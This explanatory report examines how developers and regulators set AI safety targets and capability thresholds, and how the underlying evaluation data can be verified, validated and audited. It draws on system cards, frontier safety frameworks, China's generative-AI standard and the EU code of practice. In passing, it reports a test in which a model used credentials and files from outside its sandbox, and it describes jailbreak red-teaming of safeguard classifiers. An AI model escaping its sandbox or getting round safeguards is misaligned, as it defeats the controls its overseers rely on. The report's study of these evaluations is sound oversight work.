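# Validation of the data behind published AI safety performance targets

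## Safety targets and the data that stand behind them

An AI safety performance target is a published value, level or test result that some measurement of an AI system's safety should reach, sometimes by a stated date. AI developers and some regulators publish such targets. The systems are mostly language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from very large bodies of text and then write text in reply to a user or, with tools attached, write and run code and operate other software. Nobody can tell from the program itself how it will respond to a person who wants help with a crime, so developers give the model test requests, record what it does and count the results. Much of this testing takes place inside the companies that make the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). The company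 that has to meet a target therefore often produces the evidence that it has met it.

Developers report a model's test results at release in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on training data, use of the model inside the company, dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes an older model, Claude Opus 5, for comparison. It reports that Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 99% of a set of test conversations about child safety, with a margin of error of two percentage points. That result is for Opus 5 on claude.ai, where Anthropic places a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) before every conversation. Without the system prompt, Opus 5 behaved appropriately in 86% of the conversations.

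Anthropic set no target alongside this 99% figure. If it had promised in advance that no more than 2% of such conversations would go wrong, the figure would show that it had kept the promise only if the count were correct, the test conversations resembled those that people who mean harm to children actually attempt, the graders meant by "appropriate" roughly what the reader means, and the tested model were the one the public uses. Even then, Anthropic could still have missed the target, because the margin of error is two percentage points and the true rate could be as low as 97%, or three failures in a hundred.

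### Indicators, targets, thresholds and checks

The share of conversations that go wrong is a safety indicator, meaning a quantity measured to assess safety. A promise to keep that share at or below 2% would be a safety performance target. This indicator has no target, so readers can only compare it with the same figure for other models or with their own sense of what is tolerable.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards. Crossing one gives the developer a duty to act and, unlike missing a target, is not in itself a failure. Developers set out their thresholds, tests and safeguards in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under Anthropic's policy, a model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully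 help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. OpenAI concluded in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

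Thresholds like CB-2 are defined in words, so it can be hard to tell how a measured number bears on them. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on biology, graders estimated that the work people did with the model's help would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can see the estimate rise but can't tell how close the model is to the threshold.

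Verification means checking that a reported figure follows from the records and the stated method. To verify the 99% figure, a checker would need the transcripts, the verdict on each one and the counting rule, and would then redo the calculation. Validation means checking that the figure supports the safety claim based on it. A test full of easy conversations could pass verification and still fail validation. A figure needs more validation when people claim more from it. The claim "Opus 5 seldom erred in these simulated conversations" needs little beyond a correct count, while "Claude is of no use to child abusers" needs a great deal. Validation is part of what OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) calls an assessment, the broader judgement about whether the evidence supports a claim, as distinct from an evaluation, which is a single test or measurement.

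An audit is an examination of claims and practices against stated criteria by someone independent of those who made them. Anthropic's own staff can verify the 99%, and can try to validate it, but they cannot audit it. Audits vary in depth and in the auditor's independence. An auditor might only recount the verdicts, or might also examine whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. Outsiders may also red-team a system, which means trying to make it fail as an attacker would, for example with misleading instructions, role-play or repeated questions. Red-teaming produces new measurements but need not involve examining the developer's existing ones, so it is not necessarily an audit.

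### From a choice of risk to a published figure

A rate such as 99% comes at the end of a series of decisions, and the developer normally takes all of them.

A safety target begins with the choice of a risk. Anthropic bases its standard tests on its Usage Policy, which lists forbidden uses, and divides the policy into 16 areas for its single-question tests. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that choosing what to measure, designing a metric and building the instrument are separate but interdependent tasks. Their example is misinformation. Whether a statement is false can be settled from the model's output, but finding out whether people would believe it takes a study of people, and finding out how it would spread takes a study of the wider system. The term "child safety" is similarly loose. Anthropic uses it for behaviour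 concerning sexual abuse, grooming and the promotion of practices such as child marriage, but a parent might take it to include how a chatbot treats a twelve-year-old user (claude.ai admits only adults). A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after.

The difficulty and form of the test items can change the result considerably. For Anthropic's multi-turn tests, in which a conversation runs over several exchanges, the company's policy experts specify an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's lines. The 99% figure comes from conversations with these simulated users. Opus 5 scored perfectly on single harmful requests about child safety, with or without the system prompt, but its score fell to 86% in longer conversations without the system prompt. Test items can also be harsher than ordinary work. For Claude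 Mythos 5.2, Anthropic built more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks had no solution except escape. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary work.

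Developers also revise their test items, which makes old and new figures hard to compare. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on single harmful requests, using a partly refreshed set of English-only prompts. A year later, the company ran its single-request test in seven languages and reported a rate of 94.67% for Fable 5.1 without a system prompt. The gap might reflect the model, the languages, the new items or all three.

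Developers must next decide which version of the model to test, and in what surroundings. Training produces a series of snapshots, and developers also keep "helpful-only" variants without safeguards. For the harmful-request and child-safety tests on Fable 5.1, Anthropic used the final snapshot, with a near-final system prompt for the claude.ai results. It left out the further layers that protect the live product, such as real-time monitoring, so the results probably make the product look somewhat less safe than it is. The surroundings also include the harness, which is the set of tools, prompts and control software used to run the model in a test. The harness has little effect when a model answers one question but a large effect when it works through a long task. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million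 to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

The people who run a test must decide how often to repeat it, because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. Anthropic's new test on influence operations has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, so a single conversation out of the 160 moves the result by about 0.6 of a percentage point. They also decide what to do when parts of a test break. When a new sandbox disabled two tasks in one of Anthropic's automated attack tests, the company dropped them, added seven others and ran the test again on four models.

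A grader, either a person or another model, marks each response as a pass or a failure using a rubric that the developer normally writes. In one test, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection and then described in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic counted such responses as failures, and says it grades strictly on purpose to see more of the ways a model can go wrong. A health worker might well have passed some of them. The grader may also apply the rubric incorrectly.

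After grading, the results are combined into an overall score. In the child-safety test, a conversation counts as a success only if the model behaves appropriately throughout, which is stricter than averaging over replies. Other rules are more a matter of convenience. Opus 4.1 scored 98.45% with standard thinking and 99.06% with extended thinking (in which the model reasons at length before answering), and the published 98.76% is the midpoint, regardless of which setting people used more. An average can also hide where the failures are. Fable 5.1 scored almost two points below Opus 5 on harmful requests without a system prompt, and most of that gap came from questions about illegal drugs.

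The developer then chooses what to publish. Anthropic published both the 99% and the 86%. If it had published only the figure for claude.ai, outsiders could not have known how much of the result depended on the system prompt. The developer also decides what to redact. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

The last step, comparing the result with the target or threshold, also leaves room for judgement. Anthropic tested a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 on its ability to plan and run a covert influence campaign. The score fell within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (scores were too close to the top to tell models apart) and because it used simulated people as targets. Both are reasonable criticisms,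 but the simulated targets were part of the design before anyone saw the score, and Anthropic decided afterwards how much that limitation should count. Thresholds can also change. The August risk report lists updates to the ones for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

### Degrees of developer control

Evaluation data are self-controlled when the organisation being judged decides how they are designed, collected, scored, stored and released. Design includes the choice of risk, items, model version and harness, and scoring includes grading and aggregation. The published figure doesn't show how the transcripts were stored, but nobody can check the count unless the developer has kept them and will share them. From what Anthropic has described of how it produced the 99%, that figure rests on self-controlled data. The figure may still be correct, and Anthropic's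 decision to publish the 86% next to it suggests that the company was not set on flattering itself, but outsiders have to take every stage on trust. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) argues that numbers make this easy to forget, because a quantity looks objective and hides who chose it and what they stood to gain. The paper also notes that companies use the same evaluations to market their products and to argue about regulation.

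Developers have partial control over much of the published data. For example, a developer can run a test that outsiders wrote. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 includes the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a public set of questions written by academic researchers. In such cases the developer has no control over the questions, though it may still choose the settings and when to report the results.

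A developer's policy can also determine what counts as a break in an outside firm's test. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, using tasks from Anthropic's earlier system cards, and reported 11 possible breaks. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic said that one was permitted repair work and that the other ten consisted of requests its policy allows individually, although four of those ten ended in a working exploit with the help of a weaker model. Test items supplied by a developer can still produce a result unfavorable to it. OpenAI supplied UK AISI with malicious cyber queries for a test of GPT-5.5, and the institute's red team found a single attack pattern that got forbidden content out of the model across those queries.

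Outsiders may also bring their own test and depend on the developer only for the model. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, had access to versions of GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, three weeks before release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. The outside test evidently helped, but it also shows that a result applies to a particular variant on a particular date, and OpenAI decided which variants SecureBio saw. Similarly, Help Net Security reported that METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2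 before release. According to thezvi, METR received an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. That difference errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous ability, but the same can't be assumed in a test of good behaviour.

Developers have the least control over a safety evaluation when an outsider runs all of it after the model's release. The firm Gray Swan writes its own benchmarks, keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data, runs them on new models and publishes every result in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, and scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones. The developer still decides which model and which safeguards outsiders can reach through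 its public service. Anthropic's system card also lists Gray Swan as one of the outside testers of Fable 5.1, so the same firm can be more independent of a developer in some of its work than in the rest.

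## Targets that developers set for themselves

Developers set themselves three kinds of target: capability thresholds, published figures for how well their safeguards work, and announced goals with dates attached. They rarely specify all four things an outsider needs to know to check a target: what result counts, which test will produce it, when it is due, and what the developer will do if the result is unfavorable.

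### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds. OpenAI defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

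Most thresholds in OpenAI's framework are described in words, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) single out a numerical one for AI self-improvement in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, an assessment by the research group SaferAI. A model reaches this threshold if it produces a generation's worth of progress (OpenAI's example is the step from its model o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

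The cybersecurity threshold depends more on judgement. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on both internal test results and expert assessments.

A model at High must have safeguards. Stelling and colleagues read the framework as committing OpenAI to halt further development at Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post criticizing the 2025 version, objects that the framework contains little about the tests themselves, sets no level of assurance for the safeguards and leaves the response to Critical unfinished. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Reaching Critical does not by itself prevent a release, since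 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at that level for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework Critical Capability Levels. They mark a "heightened risk of severe harm", but Stelling and colleagues found no definition of "heightened" or "severe". For each level, Google DeepMind recommends a degree of protection against theft of the model, using a scale from the research institute RAND, and explains its choice. The framework is less specific about safeguards against misuse, listing measures that the response "may include".

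Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are also stated in words, but its threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model crosses that threshold if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at double the rate expected without significant help from AI and automation is plausibly the main cause.

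Doubling here means fitting two years of progress into one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and make their methods three times as efficient. The combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling would require an 81-fold gain in one year. An 18-fold gain, twice the usual 9, would fall far short. Nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without AI assistance, so Anthropic has to estimate that baseline, and whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on that estimate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) replaced this version in July, and the company has since updated the threshold.

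Anthropic used to attach a firmer consequence to crossing a threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3, in effect since February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

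Anthropic still promises to delay under some conditions. If it has a model past the AI research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections fall short of theirs. Both promises depend on Anthropic's view of other companies' unreleased work, and the company concedes that it often won't know enough to tell whether they apply.

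### Figures for safeguards

The second kind of target would concern how often safeguards work. A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A blocking rate is the share of harmful exchanges stopped by a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations. An over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. It matters because a model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate.

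System cards report many safety test results, such as the 94.67% harmless response rate for Claude Fable 5.1, but usually without a level that the result was supposed to reach, and so without a deadline for reaching it or a consequence for missing it. Stelling and colleagues looked for such levels in the frameworks of 12 companies and found none. They would have counted, for example, a success rate below 1% for jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) or a refusal rate above 99%.

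Anthropic comes closest to a standing promise in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, where it commits to keeping its protections against biological and chemical misuse at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026. In the same passage, it declines to guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers because they adapt. That reason is fair, but the company could still promise a result on a fixed set of attacks at each release, and a limit on over-refusal so that it could not meet the target simply by refusing more requests.

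### Dated goals and the red-teaming example

The Roadmap also sets goals with deadlines. For example, Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that investigates cyber attacks on some of its products with little or no human involvement, and to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic hopes that public deadlines will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments to cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. The public version is redacted, but the board and all full-time employees see the whole text.

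Anthropic calls these goals "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. The announcement of the new policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), describes them as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". The policy does require the company to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports, which outsiders review in some circumstances.

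Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former Roadmap entries, preserves the 19 February 2026 wording of a goal that has since concluded. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. It also wanted an internal method, probably automated, for attacking the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The goal was for this method to match or exceed "the current collective abilities of all of our bug bounty participants" by 1 January 2027. Anthropic would judge success in a report on whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. It was moderately confident of success.

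On 19 October Anthropic declared that it had met the goal on 6 October. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties run between 20 April and 11 September. For each of eight bounty questions, Anthropic compared the system's result with the best human submission on each of three generations of the classifiers in its products. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

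The result looks strong. The 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they are not independent trials, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. If the system and the best human were evenly matched, the system would beat the human on all eight questions only about once in 256 tries. The doubts are about what Anthropic compared and how it scored the results.

The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison covered only biological classifiers. The system may do equally well against chemical ones, but the October announcement contains no evidence of it.

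The goal also referred to collective ability, and Anthropic compared the system with the best single submission in each pair. The best of many entries is a demanding standard, and it may be the relevant one for an attacker, who needs only one working jailbreak. But a defender needs to find as many weaknesses as possible. Suppose that bounty participants found twenty different ways past a classifier and the system found one that worked better than any of them. The system would win the pair, even though the participants together had taught Anthropic more. The phrase "more substantial in aggregate" therefore seems to require comparing the breadth of findings as well. Anthropic states that its findings passed that test but does not say how many distinct jailbreaks either side found.

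The standard varied slightly. The February goal was for the method to match or exceed the participants, while Anthropic wrote in its April policy that internal red-teaming should perform "better" than they do. The difference hardly matters with 23 wins and a tie, but it could have decided a closer result.

In October Anthropic published the number of pairs, the wins, the dates and the time taken. It did not publish the questions, the scoring rule, the number of participants, who the graders were or the report it had said it would use to judge the goal. It also did not say what access the system had. An internal tool might have unlimited queries to a classifier or be able to see its scores, while bounty participants might not. Anthropic had never promised to make the report public, and it planned a fuller blog post. It has good reason to keep working jailbreaks for biological weapons secret,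 but the number of submissions and the scoring rule would be of little use to an attacker.

Outsiders supplied the human submissions for this comparison, but Anthropic controlled the rest. Verification would require the 24 pairs of scored results and the rule for comparing them. Validation would also require working out what the result means for safety. The goal concerned Anthropic's ability to find holes in its classifiers, so success shows that the company has a better tool for testing them. It doesn't show that the classifiers became harder to break, or that the tool can match state-sponsored attackers, whom Anthropic named in February as a reason for building it.

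### What happened to the other goals

Anthropic's archive has four more goals from February 2026.

| Goal | First due date | Outcome | Reason given for changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious "moonshot" security projects | 1 April | Anthropic had begun two by 2 April. It postponed the first phase of one from 15 May to 30 September, and in October judged both "broadly achieved" | It moved resources to general security improvements, where it expected greater safety benefits |
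| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | Anthropic finished it on 29 March and decided on 5 May not to set a follow-up goal | A larger project was under way, and other internal processes would keep it moving |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | On 8 July Anthropic declared that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled the goal | None needed; new policy goals followed in October |
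| Keep Claude's training and behaviour in line with its constitution, the document that sets out Claude's intended character and principles | 1 October | Anthropic reworded the goal on 10 July and retired it on 19 October | It wanted time to consider which goals work best for alignment |

Anthropic's records show where a completed goal differed from the original plan. One moonshot project was a small prototype of a highly secure research environment with equally strong physical security. Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the controls it would need, but had not focused on the physical security. The first phase, which had a deadline, required only the inventory and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, so calling the goal "broadly achieved" is defensible, though a reader who remembered only the project's description would expect more. The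 other project produced a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic renamed it from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because the old name suggested too narrow an approach.

The constitution goal is the hardest to classify. It included a systematic check of a sample of training data and thorough red-teaming of the company's arguments that its models are well aligned. Anthropic ran the training-data check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed and stopped running it routinely. A later repeat found nothing either. Dropping the check is sensible if the existing reviews are good, but the check and the reviews could also have missed the same problems. Anthropic acknowledged that it had done less red-teaming than it intended when it wrote the goal, so by its own account it fell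 short on part of the goal, which was due on 1 October. The archive lists the goal as "retired".

The July rewording was smaller. Anthropic had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new text, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the updated version. The company called this a clarification, but the 90-day period now starts later.

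Of the five February goals now in the archive, Anthropic lists four as completed, one as retired and none as missed. The company has committed to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot carry them out, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a goal was changed for that reason or because priorities changed. They can at least compare the old and new wording and read the stated reason.

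### Outside assessments of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues examined what the frameworks commit companies to do. They scored the 12 that developers had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria adapt risk management practice from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups and another did it for governance. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores.

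Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. The assessors also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

Measurable thresholds were among the weakest areas. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on quantitative thresholds for capability, and none scored more than 10% on quantitative thresholds for safeguards against misuse. No company stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept.

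Companies also made little provision for outsiders to repeat the tests. Anthropic scored 50% and OpenAI 25% on third-party replication of capability tests, and both companies could decide whether to involve anyone. They had the same scores on replication of safeguard tests, where the other ten companies scored 10% or less. Every company scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

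The scores measure what companies wrote down, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company with good private practices but a vague document would score badly, and one that set its thresholds far too high could score well. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, which come from an earlier proposal that SaferAI helped develop. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the current one. The finding that no company had a numerical threshold for jailbreaks or refusals is more reliable than the totals, because it doesn't depend on the weights and anyone can check it against the documents.

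The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and broader. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). OpenAI scored 2.28, which is listed as a C in the results table and a C+ in the text, and Google DeepMind received a C (2.01). Three of the nine companies failed.

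For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The reviewers found that thresholds were rarely quantitative, which left the public little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. The finding on thresholds agrees with SaferAI's but is not fully independent of it, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this area, although the institute's own panel did the grading. The institute also had to assume that the companies' official reports were true, and neither assessment tested whether a published figure was correct.

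### Are exact thresholds possible?

Anthropic's main explanation for its imprecise thresholds is that the science of testing models cannot yet support exact ones. Its original 2023 policy was more specific and included a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped that figure in October 2024, writing in the policy's list of changes that the science was too immature to predict how large the margin should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, reasoning that such tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early.

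In its February 2026 announcement, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons as its models came near the thresholds. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because answering questions about biology is far from making a weapon. The company supported a large trial of practical laboratory work, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards without waiting for certainty.

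This explanation is convincing for biological weapons, because nobody can run the decisive experiment and a precise pass mark on a poor substitute would give false confidence. The SaferAI scores also offer some support. The peer ceiling for risk analysis, the group that includes thresholds, was 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. Even so, the median score for risk analysis was 17%, well below what competitors had already managed with the same science.

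The explanation is weaker for safeguards, because developers already report refusal rates to two decimal places. A developer could publish a description of the test and a minimum score before running it, though a 99% target on easy questions would be worthless. Anthropic's red-teaming goal shows that this can be done even for a research problem. It had a deadline, a standard of comparison and a named form of assessment. It was loose because of avoidable wording, such as leaving "in aggregate" undefined.

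When the science is uncertain, developers can also set a rule for what to do if results are unclear. Anthropic's precaution over biological weapons amounts to such a rule, as does OpenAI's response when it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. If a developer published its rule in advance and specified what evidence would be enough to rule out a capability, outsiders could check whether the developer had followed the rule without first agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

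Anthropic attributes its retreat from an unconditional promise to pause mainly to competition, slow government action and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Those reasons would apply equally if every threshold were exact, so immature science does not explain why the consequences of crossing a threshold have become softer.

A vague threshold also makes it easier for a developer to change its standard after seeing a result. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded on cyber tests. xAI published the final framework in August without those thresholds. The company may have had sound reasons for removing them, but outsiders could only see that Grok 4 had exceeded them because the draft was specific enough to test.

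## Targets set by regulators and standards bodies

China's authorities require at least 90% of an AI model's sampled answers to be free of a list of risks. The European Union, California and New York let developers choose their own safety thresholds and regulate how developers justify, test or report them. MLCommons, a consortium that writes benchmarks for the computing industry, grades models on questions that developers don't see in advance.

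### China's fixed pass rates

The Cyberspace Administration of China and other departments issued Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023 (Geopolitechs, *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*). Article 17 provides for a security assessment. According to SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European organisations, technical document TC260-003 set a clear standard for that assessment. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote the document, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

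To test a model under the current standard, a provider builds three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each, and counts the results.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all listed risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
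| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

With the smallest samples, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. It can also answer 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused, and refuse 15 of the 300 it should have answered. (Sampling error means that a model close to the line could pass with one draw of questions and fail with another.)

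The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, including incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, terrorism, violence and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property; violations of people's rights, such as defamation; and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medical information. A Chinese pass rate therefore partly measures political conformity and isn't directly comparable to an American developer's harmless response rate.

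The bank of questions that a model must not refuse has to cover 13 topics, including gender, health, and China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model that refused every question about Chinese history to avoid political trouble would fail.

The standard's 90% floor is lower than the 98% or 99% that Anthropic reports on some of its tests. The floor applies to model-generated content, which the standard defines as the model's output before any further processing. A provider may also filter out some bad answers before they reach users, so the 90% does not describe how often the finished product gives bad answers.

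A single overall rate can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The main bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks concerning core values and discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. In a bank of 2,000 questions, these minimums account for 1,130, and the provider decides how to distribute the remaining 870. If privacy gets only the minimum of 20, it makes up 1% of the bank. A model that failed every question on nine such risks and passed all the others would still score about 91% on average.

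Only the 90% floor is among the current standard's main requirements. The bank sizes, sample sizes and both refusal rates, which were in the main text of the 2024 document, are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The whole standard is formally recommended rather than mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance firm. Providers still have reason to follow it, because the authorities use it in the filing process for new services. In their introduction to the State Administration for Market Regulation text, the translators question how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

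Under the 2024 document, the provider could run the assessment itself or hire a third party, and submitted the report when it filed the service. An in-house report had to be signed by the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety assessment and its legal part, though the legal representative could sign in two of these roles. A provider that fell short of a requirement could describe the measures it had taken and its plan for meeting it later. The overall conclusion would then be "partially met", so falling short did not automatically mean rejection. The current standard also calls for providers to have a process for repeating in-house assessments after important updates.

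The authorities can run their own tests. They can use the methods in the current standard as a reference, but it does not require them to reproduce particular results. The Financial Times reported in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions as part of a government review. Such a retest is a stronger check than the signatures because the provider does not choose the questions.

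### The EU's code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains no pass rate. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. The chapter applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter sets a minimum standard for risk management that goes far beyond current industry practice.

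A developer that signs the code must define tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also define tiers for other risks, but can use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

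The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for three sources of error: the model may improve after the assessment, the test may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, and users may get around the safeguards. Suppose a developer places its danger line at 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and past experience suggests that outsiders with better tools can score 15 points higher than the developer does. A measured score of 50% would then be too close to the line, because outsiders might reach 65% with the same model. The code does not specify the size of the margin. Anthropic, which dropped its sixfold margin in 2024, would have to justify some margin under the code but could describe it in words.

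A developer that finds the risk unacceptable must strengthen the safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again. This obligation is firmer than most that developers have set for themselves, but it applies only if the developer itself finds the risk unacceptable.

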